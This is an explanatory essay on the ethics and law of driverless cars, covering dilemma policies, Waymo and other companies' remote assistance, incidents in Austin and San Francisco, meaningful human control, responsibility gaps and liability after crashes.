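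The fifth policy is to choose among the three manoeuvres at random, with equal probability. The expected number of deaths would be about 0.83. The occupant would run a 23% risk of death, the person on the pavement 20%, and each of the people in the road about 13%. A lottery avoids ranking anyone's life above anyone else's, which may appeal to those who object mainly to a machine judging what people are worth. But as Harris remarks in a note, tossing a coin produces an outcome without deciding which outcome is better. A lottery could also still send the car towards someone who was safe, and that would still be choosing to kill, as it would be for a soldier who picked his victims with dice.

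If the principle covers only machines built to kill, it permits all five policies, and people would have to choose between them on other grounds.

### Too rare to matter?

Many researchers think cases like these should have little influence on the design of cars. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, by Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, discusses two of them, Johannes Himmelreich and Heather Roff. Himmelreich regards the dilemmas as artificial and unlikely, and would look instead at ordinary situations such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Roff points out that a car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty, whereas someone in a trolley case makes a single decision and knows the outcome of each option.

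The criticism is right about engineering priorities. A company that spent a year improving its cars' view of crossings would probably save more lives than one that spent it ranking victims. The German commission also put avoiding dilemmas first, through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, and limits on where cars may go.

But Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree on an answer beforehand, however rare these dilemmas are. They say the frequency is extremely hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one. The software will do something when it can't avoid hitting someone, even if its designers never thought about it. Braking in lane may be a good default, but it is still a policy, and in the example it kills more people than the alternatives would.

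Awad also made Goodall's point, in comments to Inside Science, that small risks add up over many ordinary journeys, and called this the "statistical trolley problem". This answers the objection that such emergencies are rare, but it doesn't show that the game's results apply to ordinary driving. Someone might want a car to save three people instead of one in an emergency but have no view about how much room it should leave a cyclist.

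Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues object instead that researchers are treating a political question as a moral one. A driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question about what to do, but a society writing rules for millions of cars has to ask what its members want to achieve together and how best to achieve it. In their view, each political community may rank its own ends, so a country could settle the matter through ordinary legislation without first agreeing on a moral theory.

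This is a sensible account of who should write the rules, and it gives public preferences a more natural role than the one Harris attacks. But it doesn't settle what the rules may contain. Germany's elected parliament passed the law on hijacked planes to save as many people as possible, and the judges still held that parliament had no right to authorise killing the passengers.

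## What control do people have over the driverless cars now on the road?

A rule written in advance applies to every car in a fleet. People can also use remote assistance to advise a single car during its journey. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this works in the company's robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers.

When the car's software detects something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, it sends a question to a human agent, who might have to confirm which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path for it.

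The software then checks the answer against what the sensors show and uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path. If the software finds no safe way to continue, the car stops, and a roadside crew may have to fetch it. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

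In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. The driverless-lorry company Aurora replied that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request to remote staff, for example by pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that its cars' requests are not meant to help them avoid collisions in real time, because the cars brake and swerve by themselves.

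So a Waymo agent is in the loop only when the car waits for the agent's answer before it moves. Nobody is on the loop, because the agents don't watch the cars for mistakes. In an emergency, the human is out of the loop.

### The Senate hearing

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, called for federal leadership on self-driving cars, but Senator Markey asked about the remote staff. Peña answered that "they provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) gives a fuller account of the exchange. Peña agreed that remote workers help the cars through difficult situations and that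 some of these workers are in the Philippines, but he could not say how many.

Markey objected that overseas staff might act on out-of-date information, might not know American roads, and could make the cars easier to hack. He also complained that Waymo was sending abroad the few jobs its cars had left for humans. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) quotes him as saying that these employees "may need to intervene in a split second".

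Two weeks later, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two Philippine cities. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds".

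These figures show that Markey was wrong about the split second. A question from a car to the Philippines and the answer back take about half a second in transit, not counting reaction time. Moving every agent to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds, and most people would still be too slow to help in an emergency. For anyone who wants a human to make the decision, where the agents sit matters less than the fact that nobody has the job of making it.

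Senator Edward J. Markey's complaint about secrecy is stronger. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little, since the software resolves most of them itself. But Waymo could publish the number of requests that its agents answer. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much the service depends on its staff, or how many cars would stop if the staff couldn't keep up.

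### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

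The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In this incident the car followed advice that was less safe than staying stopped, and his office cites that as a reason to doubt them. His office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still, so neither distance nor lack of time is an obvious explanation.

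The incident also makes it harder to tell guiding a car from driving it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who often criticises the industry, argues that supplying "one additional input", as Peña put it, can be enough to make someone a driver. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2, where a human shares the driving, for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. Waymo's reply to Markey cites an outside audit, which found that its practices fit the industry's definition of remote assistance. Even so, the agent's one-word answer in Austin sent the car past the bus.

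### How other companies differ

The table is based on the companies' replies and on the delays that Markey's office collected.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and propose paths | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve unusual ones that the car proposes | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
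| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | Not disclosed |

Tesla gives its staff the most control. They can take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this is a rare measure for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has used this only in training.

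According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the Chinese companies WeRide and Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, use teleoperation, meaning that a human can drive the car remotely. Waymo also told Markey that some Chinese and American competitors rely on remote driving, though Waymo has an interest in distinguishing itself from them.

A remote driver has more control than an adviser but depends much more on the connection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. Tesla's low speed limit makes sense because a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at 10 mph (16 km/h), but more than 4 metres at 50 km/h.

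Sometimes neither approach is quick enough. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer at the scene of a shooting had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way.

### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a human agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog. City officials cited company data showing that cars stood still for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power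 outage* (Wang, 2026).

A backlog like this can grow quickly. If 70 agents each need 20 seconds per answer, together they can answer 210 requests a minute. When the cars send 200 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. When they send 300, the queue grows by 90 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. The request rates and the 20 seconds are invented, but they show how a service can work well on ordinary days and fail when the same problem affects a whole city.

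Fire engines and buses got stuck behind the stopped cars. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo, according to the SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

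As a precaution, each car stopped and sent a request to a human before entering a junction. But a car that delays a fire engine can change who is likely to die, even if it hits nobody. Stanford CIS also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the agents deal with each car separately.

Robotaxis blocked streets again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, whereas SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen. Some ran out of battery and were towed. At one junction, several robotaxis queued behind a disabled one instead of going round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films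 Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). The human drivers behind them gradually realised the queue wasn't moving and overtook it.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion for the July queue, and nobody has shown that its agents had another backlog. More agents might have prevented much of the trouble in December. They would have helped in July only if the queuing cars had sent requests for advice, or if someone had been watching the whole street.

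### Meaningful human control

People clearly have some control over these cars, but it is less clear whether they have enough. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

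- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The "system" here includes the staff and the company as well as the car. Neither condition requires anyone to approve a particular act. A car could meet both with nobody watching it, and having a remote employee approve every swerve without time to look would not help it meet either. The definition therefore offers a way to keep humans responsible without having a human decide on each killing, so it can't satisfy anyone who agrees with Asaro that a human must.

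A robotaxi seems to pass the tracking test when it brakes for a child, because everyone involved wants it to avoid hitting her. NHTSA is investigating something close to the question of whether the car in Santa Monica also responded to the reasons for driving slowly near a school. In Austin, the car responded to the reason for stopping until the agent gave the wrong answer. The system as a whole failed the test there, though the car alone might have passed. The system also failed during the power cut, if letting fire engines through was among the relevant reasons.

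Tracing is harder to judge from outside. An engineer may know how the planner scores a path without knowing how often the cars block fire engines. An executive may expect the public to blame her for a death but rely on others to understand the software. The agent in Michigan understood the question, but perhaps not how much the car would rely on the answer. A company's employees can have all the necessary knowledge between them without any one of them meeting the whole condition.

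The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that "meaningful human control" had won wide support partly because people could endorse the phrase without agreeing on what it required. The two conditions may also be too vague for any company to fail. After the power cut, Waymo could claim that its cars had tracked the reasons for caution at dark junctions, and the fire department could reply that they had failed to track the reasons for keeping roads clear. The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count most. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons on a scale, from a driver's immediate intention to turn or brake to a society's general aims, such as safe roads. The scale makes the disagreement easier to describe but doesn't resolve it.

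The complaint is fair about the current definition, but regulators could make it strict enough that a company could fail to meet it. They could set a limit in advance, such as 30 seconds for a robotaxi to get out of a fire engine's way, and require the company to name a person who understands the system well enough to answer for meeting that limit. Waymo would probably have failed such a test in December.

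### What the law requires

Some countries require a company to provide such a person or an operator, but none of the main sets of rules requires a human to approve an emergency manoeuvre.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022 an automated driving system has been able to meet this requirement if it complies with national law. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems on motorways. After signalling the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. If a collision is imminent, the car must carry out the emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. A broader UN regulation, which also covers driverless cars, was due for a vote in June 2026. Its drafts relied mainly on manufacturers to show that their systems are safe and to monitor them in use.

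Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with no "user in charge", so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during these journeys. But under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A car would not meet this condition if a remote employee stood ready to veto each swerve. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

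Markey's office pointed out in March 2026 that the United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA investigates defects, requires companies to report crashes, and can attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from its usual rules. Zoox told Markey about one such exemption, which permits remote guidance but requires training and reporting. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, proposed national standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency services. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) links the proposal to the city's blocked streets. The bill, called the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026), would not put a human in the loop for emergency manoeuvres either.

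California regulates the remote link more closely. The state sets training requirements for remote operators. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has also required companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to fit each car with a voice link to a human. When officials send an emergency message to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

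Germany comes closest to giving a human the decision. Its Autonomous Driving Act requires every driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres for it. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely and then propose the manoeuvre to the supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. Even with approval, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone. The supervisor decides only on manoeuvres that can wait, and doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The car's own system handles accident avoidance, including last-second decisions.

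## Who answers for a death when nobody was driving?

After a fatal crash, police and courts usually ask what the driver saw and whether he took enough care. When a driverless car kills someone in an emergency, there is no driver, and even in Germany no supervisor has to approve the manoeuvre. Some philosophers conclude that there may be nobody to blame for such a death, even if it is the kind of death for which someone should be blamed. They call this a responsibility gap.

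### Control and foresight

Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from a common view that people can fairly be held responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control. If someone using a candle in the normal way burns his house down, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects to have to control an explosion.

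Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer's learning program was sound, but the manufacturer could not predict what the lift would learn in that building. The argument runs roughly like this:

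1. We can fairly blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. Nobody fully controls or can foresee what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. So when a learning machine causes a harm that calls for blame, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

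Matthias's lift learns by trial and error while it carries people, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Driverless-car companies generally train their software before they release it, so they can test a fixed version first. That gives them more control than the lift's manufacturer has, but they still can't foresee everything the software will do. A trained neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, and Matthias points out that engineers can only infer what it has learned from how it behaves in tests.

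The argument is weaker where it moves from the second step to the third. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly guarantees nothing about any one lift. But people often deserve blame for harms they could foresee only as a rate. A restaurant that never washes its salad can't predict which customer will fall ill, but we still blame it. A company that knows its software fails to detect one wheelchair user in a thousand is in a similar position. The argument excuses far too many people if blame requires foresight of the particular death, and if foresight of that type of death is enough, companies will often have it.

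### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known version of the argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we could charge when there is no pilot.

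If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but if the machine chose its own targets, the officer did not control whom it killed.

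The only remaining candidate is the machine, but to hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. Locking up a robot or docking its wages would not count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in that way. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to bear the blame.

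Sparrow adds that respect for an enemy in war requires at least that someone can be held responsible for killing him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who that was and what their reasons were. Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical unless someone can answer for their decisions. An army could simply assign the blame to the officer, but that would be unfair.

This premise is hard to apply to traffic. If a child runs out from behind parked cars and a careful driver cannot stop, most people accept that nobody is to blame, and they don't conclude that driving is unethical. That may partly explain the difference in treatment that Dombrovszki called a double standard. Sparrow was also thinking of future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values of their own. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like long-range artillery,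 whose users are responsible for shells that go astray. A car that scores possible paths with a formula seems much closer to artillery, so by his account the people who send it out remain responsible.

Simpson and Müller also use the comparison with child soldiers but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that when abducted children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, its leader Joseph Kony is plainly responsible because he armed them and led them into the killing. They hold that people who deploy nearly autonomous robots are likewise responsible for the robots' unjust killings. Similarly, they say that someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive.

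### Six candidates

Suppose a robotaxi turns a corner at night and kills a man kneeling in the road to pick up his shopping, because its software misclassified him as a bag. People who say that someone should be "responsible" for this may mean any of four things. They may want to blame someone, which means judging that the person did wrong and deserves reproach or punishment. They may want someone to be legally liable, which usually means paying compensation. They may want an explanation, or they may want someone to make sure it doesn't happen again.

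The car itself is a poor candidate for any of these. Taking it off the road would protect people but would not punish it, for the reason Sparrow gives. In 2018 the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors after one of its self-driving test cars moved into his lane and he fell. His claim treated the car as having a duty to obey traffic laws. The company settled, so no court decided whether a car can have duties.

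A programmer deserves blame if she skipped a test or hid a bad result. But she may have written only the code that distinguishes people from objects, while one colleague chose the training examples and another approved the release. If they all worked competently and nobody thought of kneeling people, it is hard to blame any one of them.

The company that made the system is a better candidate, because it combined their work and decided when the result was ready. American courts have used two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer alternative. A victim's family can win under either test without identifying an engineer who was at fault, but they may still need expensive experts to show that different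 software would have recognised the man.

The operator chooses the streets, hours and weather in which the cars run, and can stop the whole fleet. Suppose its cars had nearly hit three other kneeling people that month, and its managers had kept the service running at night. Those managers would be much more clearly at fault than the programmer. Waymo both makes the driving system and operates the cars.

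A private owner would have to maintain the car and keep its software up to date. British law lets insurers exclude or limit payment for an owner's own losses if those losses result from the owner knowingly failing to install a safety-critical update. A passenger, who only chose the destination, would rarely have done anything wrong.

| Candidate | Blame | Compensation | Explanation | Preventing a repeat |
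|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No | No | Its records help investigators | No |
| Programmer | For her own carelessness | Usually the employer pays | Of her own work | With the company's approval |
| Maker | If it knew of the danger or should have | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | If it ignored warnings or ran the car in unsuitable conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | For neglecting the car or its updates | Through insurance | Limited | By maintaining the car |
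| Passenger | Only for interfering | Rarely | As a witness | No |

Before a car has hit anyone, lawmakers can decide that the maker must pay, that the operator must hand over its records and that both must correct the fault. They can't assign blame in advance, because naming someone as the culprit in a law doesn't make that person guilty.

An explanation may also be harder to give than the table suggests. After Elaine Herzberg's death, investigators could work out how Uber's software had classified her at each moment. With a system that has learned to drive from examples, they might be able to show that it mistook a kneeling man for a bag without finding out why. The tracing condition for meaningful human control is even harder to meet, because somebody must have understood the system's abilities and effects before the crash.

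### How much failure is acceptable?

Simpson and Müller think that Sparrow looks for blame in the wrong place, and they use the example of a bridge to explain why. The builder has to meet a required standard, an official inspects the bridge, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame and the inspector probably is too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could have done more good elsewhere.

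They call the reliability that morality or law requires of a system its tolerance level. For some products, a single failure can't show whether the product meets that level. In their example, an anti-malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. Somebody has to count cases across the whole population to tell whether the drug stays within that limit. The manufacturer may owe a patient who hallucinates compensation even if it did nothing wrong in selling the drug.

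Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows driverless cars one death per 200 million miles. A fleet that drives a billion miles is then allowed five deaths. If it kills 15 people, something has probably gone wrong, but the total doesn't show which ten deaths were the excess ones. All 15 families could say that the company failed to meet the standard, but none could prove from the total that their relative would otherwise have lived.

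A low death toll can also hide a fault that someone should have corrected. If the company knew that its cars mistook kneeling people for bags and could have fixed this cheaply, it could hardly defend itself by pointing out that only four people had died. Simpson and Müller can agree, since their standard for autonomous weapons is that the risk to civilians be lower than the risk from human soldiers and also as low as is technologically feasible.

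They also limit how a regulator may reduce the total, using an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives but does so by putting a minority in greater danger than before. A driverless fleet that made roads safer overall but more dangerous for wheelchair users would be open to the same objection.

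This account explains why a death can have no culprit without anything having gone wrong morally, but it depends on somebody setting the standard well. Simpson and Müller give that job to public authorities, and think the authorities are to blame if they fail to do it.

### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider whether users of driverless cars should answer for crashes. They worry that if manufacturers had to pay for every crash, they might stop developing cars that could save lives. But they wouldn't free manufacturers of liability altogether, partly because liability gives companies a reason to keep improving their cars. They mention the Ford Pinto as a case of a company selling a car it knew had serious safety defects.

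They would accept requiring users to watch the road and intervene, but only while users have a real chance of preventing crashes. Once cars fail so rarely that people can't stay alert for the next failure, convicting a user of killing someone through inattention would, in their view, be a kind of defamation by the state.

The alternative is to hold users responsible for the risk they take by travelling in a car at all. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to spread the cost over all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage, rather than blame the person whose car happens to crash. She was unlucky, but she did nothing that other users didn't do.

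Part of each robotaxi fare could go toward compensation for deaths. If a fleet gave 100 million rides a year and killed ten people, and each death cost 10 million dollars, the charge would be one dollar a ride. These figures are invented, but they suggest that victims' families could receive large sums without any passenger paying much.

The scheme works well as compensation, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge that users who pay into it have done nothing blameworthy. If every company paid the same rate, the scheme could also weaken companies' incentive to fix their cars, so insurers would need to charge more for fleets that crash more often. The passenger pays a dollar for her share of the responsibility, while the pedestrian still bears the risk of being killed.

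### Is there a gap at all?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist, because either a harm is blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. They think the real question is whether people build these machines to keep risk at a morally acceptable level.

The argument against a responsibility gap is hard to answer. If everyone involved took proper care, the death was an accident and there is nobody we ought to blame. If someone did not take proper care, we can blame that person. A gap would exist only if a death called for blame although nobody was at fault, and it isn't obvious how a death could do that.

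Someone who believes in the gap might reply that the car did something we would blame a human driver for, such as passing a cyclist at high speed with only a few centimetres to spare. But we would blame the human because he didn't care or didn't look, and if a burst tyre had caused the same movement, it would be an accident. So we can't settle the matter from what the car did without some fact about the people who built or operated it. The reply would be stronger for Sparrow's robot pilot, which acts on values of its own.

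In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. This seems right about explanation and compensation, because people have often invented new ways to assign those. It is less convincing about punishment, because changing our practices would not make a car able to suffer.

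Kiener (2025) goes further and argues for "responsibility abundance", in which many agents are responsible for a harm caused by AI. That fits the table above, where several people or companies may bear some responsibility. But a grieving family may want to find one person who deserves serious blame, and there may be no such person if a dozen people each made a small, excusable mistake.

Peter Königs is more cautious than those who deny the gap. According to Marc Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but holds that these need not be a problem. Champagne thinks this position is unstable because the word "gap" implies that something is missing that ought to be there. He compares a gap that isn't a problem to a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right about the word, but Königs could say "deaths for which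 nobody is to blame" instead, and we would still have to work out how much it matters that nobody is to blame.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also criticizes the concept of a responsibility gap, and proposes replacing it with two that are more precise. It is easy to confuse a death that is nobody's fault with one where somebody is at fault but outsiders can't find out who. The second kind probably matters more for driverless cars now, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Access to the companies' records, rather than better philosophy, might help the families in those cases.

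### Wanting a culprit

When someone dies, people may want to punish somebody even if nobody deserves it. John Danaher called this the retribution gap. It arises if the robot is not a suitable target for punishment and its makers did nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher worried that people might then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. The scapegoat could be the nearest human operator, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

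*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whom people blame by describing fatal crashes to American residents recruited online. Some of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver who could overrule the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver deserved blame and how far each had caused the death, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team combined the two ratings.

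When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The table shows average scores from the second study (779 participants) for cars that stayed on course and killed someone. The machine's score combines ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

| Who controlled the car | Human's score | Machine's score |
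|---|---|---|
| Human only | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with human as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine only | 32.6 | 75.6 |

A machine scored 16 points lower when a human backup had also failed than when it drove alone. This drop seems to come more from the human's presence than from sharing control. In the team's first study, with 786 participants, two machines sharing control scored about 68 each, while a machine sharing control with a human scored 57 as main driver and 53 as backup. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

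The last row suggests that people would still find someone or something to blame when a car has no driver. They blamed the car or its manufacturer about as much as they blamed a human driving alone. They also gave the human aboard a blame score of 32.6, even though that person had no control. This isn't strong evidence of scapegoating, because the car or its manufacturer scored slightly higher than that when a human drove an ordinary car.

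The results were different when every option would kill someone. In a third study, with 973 participants, the car could hit either five pedestrians or one, and it hit the five. Blame for humans and machines did not differ significantly, and a fully autonomous car that stayed on course scored only 35.5. People may therefore be much less inclined to look for someone to blame after an unavoidable collision than after an ordinary mistake, although the two scores come from separate studies.

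These were short, invented stories, and most participants in 2017 had probably never been in a driverless car. Awad and colleagues also note that participants may have used "blame" only in the sense in which people blame a forest fire for destroying houses. They worried that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when a human had also made a mistake, and suggested that safety might have to depend on national regulation instead of lawsuits.

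### The law after a crash

A Miami jury faced such a case in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he had to watch the road. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it the car drove through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

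The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury blamed the human twice as much as the manufacturer, which fits the pattern in the experiments. The punitive damages suggest that jurors were not especially lenient towards Tesla, but we can't predict from one verdict what other juries would do.

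McGee's presence makes the case a poor guide to driverless cars. The aftermath of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a better one. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

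Cruise's first accounts to officials left out or obscured the dragging. California suspended its permits to run driverless cars that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision. In 2024 the state's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise 112,500 dollars, and Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA 1.5 million dollars over its incomplete crash reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of 500,000 dollars. These three penalties, about 2.1 million dollars in all, were for what the company told officials, not for how the car drove.

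The case shows that regulators can do a lot even when there is no driver to blame. They stopped the service and required a proper account, and Cruise changed its software. Nobody at Cruise had decided to drag a woman along the road, and it would be hard to show that any single engineer should have foreseen that exact sequence. But the people who decided what to tell investigators had time to think and knew the relevant facts, so they easily met Matthias's conditions for blame.

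Britain has written a similar division into law. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The family doesn't have to prove a defect in the software first. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and the regulator can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation.

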